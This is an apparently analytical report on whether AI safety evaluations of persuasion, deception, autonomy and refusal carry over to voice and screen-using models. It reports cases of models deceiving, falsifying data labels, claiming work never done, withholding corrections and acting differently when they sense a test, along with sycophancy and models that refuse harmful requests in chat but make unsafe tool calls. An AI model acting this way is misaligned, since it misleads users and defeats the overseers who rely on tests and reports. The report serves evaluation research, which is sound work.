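Under the thresholds it then used, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low persuasion risk in voice and just over the line into medium in text. The lower voice rating may not mean that speaking made the model less persuasive, because the two studies also differed in what they measured and what they compared GPT-4o with. The text study measured opinions on selected political topics and compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The voice study measured party preference, which is probably harder to shift than a view on one policy, and compared GPT-4o with people who were also speaking.

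The comparison with human speakers is more informative. In the 2025 text experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, well above the 4.7 points that online workers achieved by typing in the 2026 experiments. Yet in speech, a version of GPT-4o from about the same time was less persuasive than humans. This would be expected if talking helps people more than it helps the model. But the experiments differed in their issues, countries and instructions, and OpenAI's human speakers may have been better persuaders than the online workers. OpenAI also gives no margins of error for the 65% and 78%.

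Newer models may be more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points in text, about three points more than the August 2024 version, and the difference seems to come from OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI's 2024 study is therefore weak evidence of how a 2026 voice model would compare with a human speaker.

#### A spoken conversation about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. A control group recorded its own views, and everyone else had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone.

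People moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one. With no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". On a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about 10, 4 and 4 points. The largest is close to the 9.4-point average in the 2025 text experiments, although those models had instructions to persuade. A model can therefore produce effects of a similar size by talking, but the topic and control group were different, so this doesn't show that speech and text are equally persuasive.

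The trial also gives some evidence on whether warmth or argument changed people's opinions. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the transcripts and judged GPT-4o sycophantic in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on GPT-4o's instructions. Sycophantic meant that it flattered people or softened its disagreement until it barely challenged them. People who encountered sycophancy felt that the model agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. The model changed opinions most when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. It introduced new evidence in 98% of those conversations, compared with 88% when it argued the opposite, and it hedged and changed the subject less.

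This fits the idea that information persuades and flattery only makes the conversation nicer, but the support is weaker than it looks because nearly every conversation was sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of sycophancy runs from about −0.54 to 0.44 points on the 11-point scale, so the study could have missed an effect nearly half the size of the largest shift. The researchers also didn't assign sycophancy at random. The difference in evidence may reflect the topic, since good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be harder to find.

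GPT-4o wrote the replies in this trial, and a separate synthesiser spoke them. People could interrupt the system, but it was closer to a cascaded voice pipeline than to an audio-native model like GPT-Live. An audio-native model might hear hesitation or irritation in someone's voice and change its approach, so the trial may understate how persuasive such a model can be.

#### Does it matter which voice people hear?

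In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University put 4,300 people in phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same instructions, but each was randomly given a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Overall, the two kinds of voice were equally persuasive, but female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. Male-sounding voices showed no similar drop.

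The experiment had no text group, so it can't show whether the agents were more or less persuasive by phone than by text. It does show that voice can affect persuasion on particular topics even when the average shows no effect. A developer who tests one voice on a few issues could easily miss this.

Research on selling products has similar results. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia) reports a field experiment with voice chatbots in which no single voice worked best. Gentle and stern tones worked better than flirtatious ones, and the effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price and the day of the week. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) describes earlier comparisons of text and voice as mixed, and suggests that the quality of the synthetic speech may partly explain why. In that study, a voice that stressed the right words seemed more human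 and gave people a better opinion of the brand. Older experiments with flat, robotic voices may therefore underestimate how persuasive current models are. But improving someone's opinion of a brand is very different from changing their mind about immigration, and none of this research covers phone scams or emotional reliance, where tone may matter far more.

### What a direct comparison would need

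No large experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to speak or type with the same model and then compared how much their political opinions changed. In October 2026, Frantzi and colleagues described the evidence comparing voice agents with text agents as sparse.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) has the design that comes closest to answering this question. GPT-5 argued with one group in text and another in audio, on the same kinds of topics and for the same four turns. Both groups changed their views significantly more than a control group did. But the text group had only 32 people and the audio group 24. Groups that small give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between speech and text only if the difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is very large for this kind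 of research. The audio group could also read the argument in an on-screen transcript.

In real products, too, a voice assistant that shows text or sends a page of figures during a call is less limited by speaking speed. Its persuasiveness might therefore be closer to the text result, plus any effect of the voice itself.

A useful trial would randomly assign people to talk or type with either a model or a skilled human. Comparing the two AI groups would show whether speech changes the model's effect, and comparing them with the two human groups would show whether the model is still more persuasive than skilled humans when both speak. The model should have the same instructions and time in both media, and the researchers should count its claims to separate the effect of the voice from the effect of making fewer claims. With GPT-Live, they should also record when the voice model delegates,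 because it may have fewer facts to offer on its own.

A trial with somewhat more than a thousand conversations per group could test whether speech causes the loss that the word counts predict. In the 2026 text experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,396 conversations for the slowed-down AI and 1,081 for the coached debaters, which let them estimate the difference between the two to within about 1.7 points either way. Groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.4 points, which is roughly the predicted loss. Detecting a one-point difference would take more than five times as many conversations.

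## Do tests for deception still work on a model that speaks?

Deception tests need a record of the truth to compare with what the model said. If an evaluator knows that a search tool was off, "I looked it up" is false whether the model typed it or spoke it, so tests like this can work for speech with some redesign. Tests that compare a model's written reasoning with its answer are harder to adapt, because a voice model may have no readable reasoning of its own. For both kinds of test, a good honesty score in text is weak evidence that a voice model is honest, since its developer trains it separately and it may be summarising another model's work.

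### What the text tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether a model misleads users about its work. In one, the model does coding tasks chosen to tempt it into dishonesty, and OpenAI measures how often its final response is misleading, such as when it claims to have checked something it never checked or to be still working in the background when it has stopped. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In the other test, the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this, and Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions its products include to prevent this kind of deception.

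Other tests give the model a reason to lie. In one scenario from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 could report readings honestly or falsify them. It deceived in 3% of runs when its instructions stated a goal weakly and in 21% when they stated it strongly. With the strong goal, it typically reasoned that its instructions overrode its default honesty. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety training, deceived almost every time, even with the weak goal. OpenAI's o3 was almost always honest in this scenario but had a higher average deception rate than GPT-5 across all the scenarios, so models shouldn't be ranked on a single scenario.

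The helpful-only result suggests that GPT-5 is quite able to deceive and that its lower rates come from training. These tests therefore mostly measure how often a model tends to deceive, rather than how well it can. A voice model could be as able to lie as the text model behind it and still lie much more or less often.

Apollo later tested a near-final version of Astra on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. But when Apollo asked about earlier falsifications, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or withheld a correction.

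Evaluators can also look for a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its answer to help tell a lie from a mistake. According to Futurism's *Scheming AI*, OpenAI flagged 0.8% of responses from its early reasoning model o1 as deceptive. Just over half a percent of answers contained a hallucination, and about two-thirds of those seemed intentional, because the reasoning suggested the model knew the answer was wrong. OpenAI warned at the time that written reasoning might not be faithful. It now reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this method is becoming less reliable for text models too.

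GPT-Live outputs text as well as audio, according to *GPT-Live 1*, OpenAI's developer page for the voice model. But the reasoning behind an answer may take place in the backend model that GPT-Live delegates to. The table shows how this affects each kind of test.

| What the test looks for | What the evaluator needs | What GPT-Live supplies |
|---|---|---|
| False reports about work | The model's words and a log of what the system did | The words; the log has to cover the backend and its tools |
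| Lies under pressure | The model's words, a reason to lie and a known truth | The words; the evaluator builds the rest, as in text |
| Mismatch between reasoning and answer | Readable reasoning from the model that produced the answer | The backend's reasoning, if the evaluator has access to it |

### Scoring a call instead of a final message

OpenAI's two tests score a final message, but a model on a call makes claims throughout the conversation. Suppose someone phones to ask whether a nearby pharmacy is still open, and the evaluator has disabled the search tool. The model says, "Let me check," pauses, and then says, "They usually close at ten." The second sentence fails the test, as it would in writing, because it doesn't mention the missing search. "Let me check" is also a claim about work, and it is misleading only if the model never tried to search. To find out, the evaluator needs a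 log with the time of each phrase and tool call. False claims of work in progress, which OpenAI already counts in its coding test, are an obvious risk for a model that keeps talking while another model works.

Timing also complicates the comparison of reasoning with answers. A text model usually finishes reasoning before it writes its answer, whereas GPT-Live can say "that should be fine" while the backend is still working. If the backend concludes ten seconds later that it isn't fine, the reasoning contradicts the answer, but the system may have spoken too soon rather than lied. It would be fairer to judge each statement by the information the voice model had at that moment, and to check whether it corrected itself once the result arrived. Leaving the mistake uncorrected after that is much better evidence of deception than guessing wrong beforehand. This rule is based on how full-duplex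 systems work and would need testing on real calls.

The evaluator also has to rule out mishearing. If a caller asks about order 217 and the model accurately describes order 270, the caller gets false information but the model hasn't lied. Parloa, a company that sells voice agents, tested GPT-Live-1 in its benchmark *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* The model supplied a transcript of the caller's words in every run. In English and German tests with codes, this transcript matched what the system passed to other software, apart from case and punctuation. An evaluator can use such a transcript to check how the model interpreted the caller's words. GPT-Realtime, another OpenAI voice model, had no equivalent in Parloa's set-up, so honest errors would be harder to identify.

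A test with a written goal, like Apollo's, needs less redesign, because developers can give a voice model written instructions too. But a caller can add a different kind of pressure. If a caller is crying and asks whether their payment went through, a model may be less likely to admit that it doesn't know, at least if it was trained to sound warm. The sycophancy in Frantzi and colleagues' trial makes this plausible, but flattery is not the same as lying about a payment, so it is still a guess that distress in a voice causes more lies.

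### Answers assembled from another model's work

Suppose a caller asks GPT-Live to fix a program, and GPT-Live delegates the job to Astra. Astra reports, "I changed the date function, but I couldn't run the tests." GPT-Live tells the caller, "All done, the date function's fixed." Astra reported honestly and would pass OpenAI's coding test, but the caller will probably believe the fix works. Reading Astra's reasoning wouldn't reveal the problem, because GPT-Live dropped the warning afterwards. The evaluator has to compare Astra's report with the log, and then GPT-Live's words with Astra's report.

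A simple calculation shows why the second comparison matters. Assume that Astra misreports its work 1% of the time, and that GPT-Live leaves out an essential warning from 5% of Astra's honest reports. The share of callers who get a misleading account is then

1% + 0.99 × 5% ≈ 6%.

If Astra became ten times more honest, the share would fall only to about 5.1%. These rates are invented, but they show how a large improvement in a text model could make little difference to callers. Short spoken answers add to the risk because they leave little room for caveats.

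The backend's safety training, which OpenAI relies on for delegated work, should help keep Astra's report honest, but the caller hears only what the voice model passes on. An omission may also be poor summarising rather than deception. To tell which, evaluators could check whether GPT-Live omits bad news more often than equally important good news. If it omits both at the same rate, poor summarising is the more likely explanation.

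### A confident tone

Depending on the tone, a listener may hear "I think it went through" as real doubt or as a polite yes, even though the transcript is the same. OpenAI lets developers steer how GPT-Live-1 speaks, so a company could ask for a brisk, assured manner without intending to deceive anyone. Callers might then trust the model's guesses as if it had checked them.

Evaluators could measure how much a model's voice inflates trust by having some people hear a set of its statements and others read them, then asking both groups how likely each statement is to be true. If 70% of the statements are true, and readers give them an average probability of 72% while listeners give 85%, readers are about right and hearing the statements has added 13 points of unwarranted trust. Repeating the test with a flatter voice would show how much of the increase came from tone.

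Ivry and Watanabe found that sound helped judges rank deceptive content, which offers some indirect support for scoring the recording. But GPT-4o wrote that content on request, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge can hear when a model is lying.

A speaking model's deception may be hard to hear. *DecepGPT* (2026), a paper on detecting deception from video and sound, lists facial expressions, gestures, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and wording among the cues that early detection systems used. In a person, a strained voice may reflect the effort or fear of lying. A speaking model has no vocal cords to tighten, and its developer can train it to sound calm whatever it says. Listeners who rely on such cues may therefore do no better than readers at catching its lies, or do worse if a calm voice reassures them. Listeners also can't reread an answer, but they can easily interrupt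 to ask whether the model actually did what it claims. These arguments from how voices and conversations work don't settle whether people catch more of a model's lies by listening or by reading.

### What researchers have measured

OpenAI's July system card for GPT-Live reports no deception test. Its red teamers looked at scams, manipulation and impersonation, but helping a user scam someone is different from lying to the user about what work the model has done.

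自由時報's *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-Live-1.1 to developers on 19 November. The model's system card has a section called "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". The Astra card uses the same title for its two text tests, but the fourfold and tenfold improvements it reports are for Astra, not GPT-Live-1.1. How well any score in the GPT-Live-1.1 card measures deception in speech depends on whether OpenAI spoke the requests aloud, left delegation on and gave the scorer the tool log.

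Research with images comes closer to testing honesty outside text. *MoHoBench* (2025) tested more than twenty image-reading models on questions that the picture could not answer. As with the broken search tool, the evaluator knows that the model lacks the information and can check whether it admits this. A voice version would be easy to build, for example by asking what a second speaker said in a recording that has only one. But the model could fail because it misread the picture or misheard the recording, so a failure doesn't prove an intent to deceive. The models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.2, which are old by late-2026 standards.

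Many benchmarks with "deception" in their titles test whether a model can spot lies. In *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025), 12 models, most of them multimodal, judged whether people's statements in group conversations were true, false or neutral. The scores don't show whether a model lies to its own users. Such benchmarks are more useful for choosing an automated judge, but *DecepGPT* says multimodal models are prone to inventing reasons for their verdicts on deception. A tool log is much stronger evidence than a judge's impression of someone's voice. Text benchmarks of models' own deception are easier to find, and the survey *AI Deception* (2025) cites one called OpenDeception, which simulates open-ended interactions.

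Cost is a poor reason not to run spoken tests. If a voice model lied in 0.17% of calls, the same rate at which Astra falsified labels in its runs, an evaluator would need about 1,760 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. At OpenAI's price of five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1, that many five-minute calls would cost about $440, plus the cost of the backend. Building scenarios with a known truth and checking the logs would probably take far more effort than running the calls.

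### Could a synthetic voice reveal that a call is a test?

A deception test is less informative if the model behaves better because it can tell it is being tested. This is already a problem in text. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

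Synthetic speech might be another clue that a call is a test. A test caller may speak without hesitation in a silent room, and thousands of calls may use the same few voices. OpenAI is also working to make its generated content easier to identify, and a model might learn to recognise any marker added to synthetic speech to do this. It is conjecture that a model would then behave more honestly. It would have to notice that the voice was artificial, associate artificial voices with tests and change its behaviour in response. It might not make that association if many ordinary callers also used synthetic voices, as AI agents and some people with speech impairments do. An implausible story may also reveal the test long before the voice does.

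How the caller's voice affects a model's awareness of being tested would depend on the system. In a cascaded system, the text model can't hear whether the caller is human. With GPT-Live, the voice model could hear this but might not pass it on to the backend. Evaluators couldn't count signs of test awareness as Apollo did unless the voice model produced readable reasoning.

To test the conjecture, evaluators could have people make half of the calls and a synthesiser make the rest, with the same scripts and background noise. If the model lied in 6% of the human calls and 3% of the synthetic ones, about 750 calls per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If lies were as rare as Astra's false labels, evaluators would need far more calls.

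Testing on real recordings is cheaper. OpenAI tested Astra on 54,218 past coding tasks by keeping each earlier conversation fixed and having Astra produce the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, much less often than in Apollo's tests, although the tasks also differed in other ways. A developer could do the same with recorded calls from users who have agreed to share them, stopping each one just before the model reports on its work. The caller and background noise would be real, but the caller couldn't respond to the model's new turn, so the method would miss lies that come out only under further questioning.

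## Do tests of autonomous action carry over to voice models and to models that act through a screen?

In an autonomy test, the evaluator gives the model a goal and a computer, leaves it to work, and scores it on whether it finishes the task rather than on what it says. In most of these tests the model works by typing commands. The results carry over fairly well to a voice model that delegates its work to the model the developer tested, but poorly to one that does the work itself. They are only a rough guide to how well a model will do when it has to click through programs. Refusals are a separate problem, because models that decline a harmful request in chat sometimes carry it out when they have tools.

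### What autonomy tests measure

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert takes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. There are 228 of them in the current version, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and typically about four people attempt each one against the clock. METR runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

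probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, about the average for an earlier set of METR's tasks, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, and a model usually finishes several times faster than a person. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

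A text score may overstate what a model can do by voice or through a screen, because typed commands suit a language model. The computer returns exact text, nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, and the model can usually correct a failed command and run it again. In contrast, a caller expects a reply within a second or two, and a graphical program shows its state as an image that may change before the model clicks.

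A text-only test may also understate what a model could do with a screen or a voice. A company's old expense system may have no text interface, and some banks will approve a payment only by phone. A model that can only type commands fails every task that includes such a step, however capable it is otherwise.

### How much reasoning is lost in speech?

METR's tasks are typed, so the evidence on voice comes from much shorter questions. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted 2,931 items from five text benchmarks for speech. Language models removed questions that needed a diagram or too much memory and rewrote the rest so that a synthesiser could read them aloud. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 answered 74.8% correctly in text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime answered 6.1% correctly in speech. Across all five subjects, the best text model averaged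 54.0% and the best voice model 11.3%. The gap was smaller on factual recall, where GPT-5 scored 48.3% and GPT-Realtime 27.4%.

Lin and colleagues suggest that a text model can draft and revise before it answers, whereas a speaking model must commit to its first words almost immediately. But GPT-5 and GPT-Realtime are different models, and GPT-5 may simply be much better at mathematics. GPT-Realtime trails GPT-5 by 43 points, but it trails GPT-4o, an older model that averaged only 16.5% in text, by about 5. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose accurate text models for the comparison and acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of speech. The study does show that, whatever the cause of the gap, a developer shouldn't apply GPT-5's text results to GPT-Realtime.

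Other studies gave the same model the same questions as speech and as text. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) reports that speech models still answer less accurately when they hear a question than when they read it. But *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model with an average gap of only 0.7%. This model and the others in the comparison had larger gaps on tasks that needed more reasoning. Every spoken question lasted less than 30 seconds.

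In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), most of the drop in accuracy from text to speech came from one kind of logic puzzle, in which the model has to work out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements about different people. Two small models, Qwen and Phi-4, scored 86.8% and 91.6% on these puzzles in text but did no better than chance in speech. Telling them to list the people first recovered 16 and 24 points, respectively. Without these puzzles, Phi-4's overall gap between text and speech fell from 13.1 points to 3.9, and Qwen did 1.9 points better in speech.

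This matters for autonomy because long tasks also require a model to keep track of which fact belongs to which thing, such as which password opens which server. A voice model might answer short science questions almost as well as its text version and still lose track of such details in a long task. The gain from a simple instruction also shows how much a voice model's results can depend on elicitation.

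### Is a text score an upper bound for a voice model?

Delegation narrows the gap by moving the reasoning back into text. GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2% on GPQA when it delegated to GPT-5.5, compared with 45.3% for its predecessor. The best text results are still higher. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists six text models that scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of the same questions. None of the six is GPT-5.5, however, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of voice.

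Lin and colleagues built a system that allows a closer comparison. GPT-5 did the reasoning, and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turned its work into speech.

| Subject | GPT-5 in text | GPT-5 with a narrator | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 74.8% | 59.1% | 6.1% |
| Hard web searches | 12.3% | 13.0% | 0.8% |
| Graduate science | 42.2% | 31.7% | 13.0% |
| Finding details in long documents | 80.8% | 0.2% | 9.3% |
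| Factual recall | 48.3% | 31.0% | 27.4% |

The narrated system kept most of GPT-5's ability in mathematics and all of its ability in web search, but it failed almost completely on the long-document test. This test requires the exact wording of a passage, and the narrator changed it. Without this test, the average loss from narration falls from about 25 points to 11.

A voice system that acts may avoid even this loss. OpenAI's sample code connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, the company's coding agent, which works directly on the files. In the sample, Codex can only read the files, but a developer could let it change them. Only the request and the report would then pass through speech, not the exact commands.

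How much voice lowers the success rate depends on how often the work has to pass through the conversation. Suppose, for illustration, that the backend model completes half of a set of tasks in text, and each spoken exchange has a 5% chance of garbling something essential. The success rate falls from 50% to 47.5% with one exchange per task, and to about 30% with ten (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰), though a caller could correct some of the errors. A long task that begins with one spoken instruction, which is the kind autonomy tests are about, should lose very little.

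*Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) calls text input "a natural upper bound" on how well a model can do in speech. This rule is reasonable when the same model is given both versions of a test, although Qwen's small advantage in speech shows that it has exceptions. It is less reliable when the text result is older than the voice model. In the same paper, Phi-4 scored 78.4% on written questions before further training. Afterwards it scored 83.8% on written questions and 79.8% on spoken ones, so the old text score was not a ceiling on the new spoken score.

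If a system can delegate tasks to other models, the strongest of those models sets the limit on what the system can do. OpenAI did not run self-improvement tests on GPT-Live, so any estimate of how well it could help with AI research has to start from the test results of whichever backend model it uses.

### Acting through a screen

A model that operates a computer through its screen receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. Researchers often test this ability with OSWorld, a set of short tasks in programs such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. All the tasks run on the Linux system Ubuntu. Epoch AI, a research group, found that about a third of them involve more than one program.

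In mid-2025, models were far worse at tasks done through a screen than at typed work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for OSWorld and for WebArena, which tests the use of websites. They were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind.

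METR called these estimates noisy. It had only one overall score per model for OSWorld, so it assumed a β based on its own tasks and took the human times from demonstrations. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but these were probably only part of the problem. METR pointed out that models also scored poorly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a page as text.

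#### The results of 2026

Models now click much more accurately. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item in a screenshot, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on a corrected version of OSWorld. *OS-Omni* (2026) reports that people completed 72.36% of the original OSWorld tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced these with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the model has to file an expense claim through an old web portal. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, respond to a message that arrives halfway through, and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. In June 2026, the model with the best results, Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

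METR's formula can turn both scores for Opus 4.8 into rough horizons. If β is 0.6 and every task takes the median time, the 83.5% on two-minute tasks implies a horizon of about 12 minutes, and the 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks implies about 20 minutes. The two estimates are surprisingly close for such crude assumptions. A horizon at the 16-hour limit of METR's typed tasks would be 50 to 80 times as long, about the same ratio as in 2025. Opus 4.8 may not have reached that limit, though, so the gap may have been smaller.

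Newer models do better. On the part of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access, Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. These are partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint a model passes. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints, so a model that misses one gets 96% for a task it didn't finish. On the full set, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only a fifth of the tasks. Astra's 72.6% therefore doesn't mean that it completes nearly three-quarters of the tasks, and the score can't be converted into a time horizon.

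On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, Astra scored 59.3%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The 20-minute estimate from June is probably already too low for the best models.

#### Is the screen really the problem?

*OSWorld 2.0* found that models failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final checks, and rarely because they couldn't operate a program. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

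A model could make all of these errors while typing commands, but it has fewer chances to make them on METR's tasks because those are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The difference between a model's scores on METR's tasks and on OSWorld 2.0 therefore reflects both the use of a screen and the messier work. If most of the difference comes from the messier work, typed tests overstate how well a model would do on a real project through any channel, including a command line.

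An evaluator could separate the two by giving a model the same messy tasks twice, once with only the screen and once with typed commands as well. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a suitable tool, an agent system that clicks through programs in OSWorld 2.0 and can also run commands on the same machine. The combined version is more informative for a dangerous capability test because an attacker would let the model use whatever worked. A test that allows only clicks could make a model look safer than it is.

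How long a task takes a person is also a less reliable measure of its difficulty when the task is done through a screen. In the *OS-Omni* experiments, the average Mac task took people 89 steps and 165 seconds, while the average Android task took fewer steps (46) but more time (207 seconds). Some of that time is spent waiting for apps to open and respond. If a person spends half of a ten-minute task waiting, the task may be no harder for a model than a five-minute one with no waiting.

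### Models that refuse in chat and then act

Once a model can act, a developer also needs to know whether its refusals still work. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 2,304 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat message, a message with tools available, and a message with both tools and jailbreak-style pressure. The tools included functions for sending a wire transfer, retrieving a patient's record and changing a student's grade.

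A program checked every tool call against 20 rules. The rules flagged a call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or its approval field was empty or contained "skip_approval". They also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the results.

Gupta and colleagues then counted how many of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B, for instance, refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and no added pressure, it made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289, or 52%.

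| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | The same, with added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's failure rate with tools was more than twice as high, so chat refusal rates are a poor way to rank models that act. Command R's low failure rate with tools is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because it seems to reflect a general tendency not to use tools. The model used them on only 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

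Safety reminders in the system's instructions lowered every model's rate, but by different amounts. Compared with neutral instructions, they cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised Mistral's rate from 25% to 49%.

The experiment doesn't prove that having tools caused the failures. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the other versions asked for specific ones by name, so the wording differed as well as the model's access to tools. A small change in wording might also have reversed some of the chat refusals. Testing a second chat version of each request would show how often that happens. But *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), an earlier study, found the same pattern, so these particular prompts are unlikely to be the cause.

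#### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in each model that separates harmful chat requests from harmless ones, which researchers call the refusal direction. This signal was weaker when tools were present in four of the five models, with Llama the exception. In all five, a randomly chosen run with unsafe calls usually had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe run, between 76% and 86% of the time depending on the model.

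The weak signal seems to be only part of the cause. The researchers reset it to its level in the matching chat message and ran the harmful requests again. This stopped 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command R's and 13% of Llama's. It stopped 90% of Gemma's, but Gemma had made few to begin with. When the reset prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call rather than a safe one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

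In Mistral, strengthening the signal a little further cut unsafe calls from 27% of harmful requests to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. But an increase large enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also stopped 87% to 90% of the harmless ones. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts, which makes it more promising as a warning for a monitoring system than as a way to make the model safer.

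All five are open models that are much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to Astra or Claude. Developers can also train and test a model's actions directly. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, a set of tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 22.0% for Sol and 11.5% for Opus 5. An automatic reviewer that checks actions reduced Astra's rate to 1.8% and Sol's to 4.3%. The benchmark doesn't compare chat refusals with tool calls, so it can't show whether the gap between them has closed in these models. But failure rates differ widely between models with broadly similar text abilities, so developers have to measure actions separately.

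GPT-Live-1's score of 0.97 on illicit behaviour is based on its responses to spoken requests. A developer who connects it to tools such as a payment system also needs to test what the backend does with those requests, using a log of every call the backend makes.

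## Which dangerous abilities appear only when a model can speak, hear or see?

Strictly speaking, the only new abilities are imitating voices and interpreting sounds and images. A written test can't show whether a model can sound like someone's daughter, recognise a stranger's voice or see what went wrong in a photograph of a culture dish. Fraud, emotional reliance and laboratory help are already possible through text, but a voice or a camera may make them cheaper or easier. Developers therefore need new tests for the new abilities, while for the existing ones they need to measure how much voice or vision adds to the text result.

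| Area | What sound or images add | What a text model can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone fraud | Imitating a particular person's voice | Write the script, and hold the conversation if other software does the speaking |
| Emotional reliance | Nothing proven so far, though a voice may deepen it | Act as a confidant for weeks |
| Inference about people | Recognising a voice or face, or placing a photograph | Guess from what someone writes |
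| Laboratory help | Reading a photograph that the user can't interpret | Advise on a problem that the user can describe |

### Impersonation and phone fraud

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A fraudster could also clone the voice of a relative in trouble or a company's chief executive, so the first thing to test is whether listeners accept a clone as the real person.

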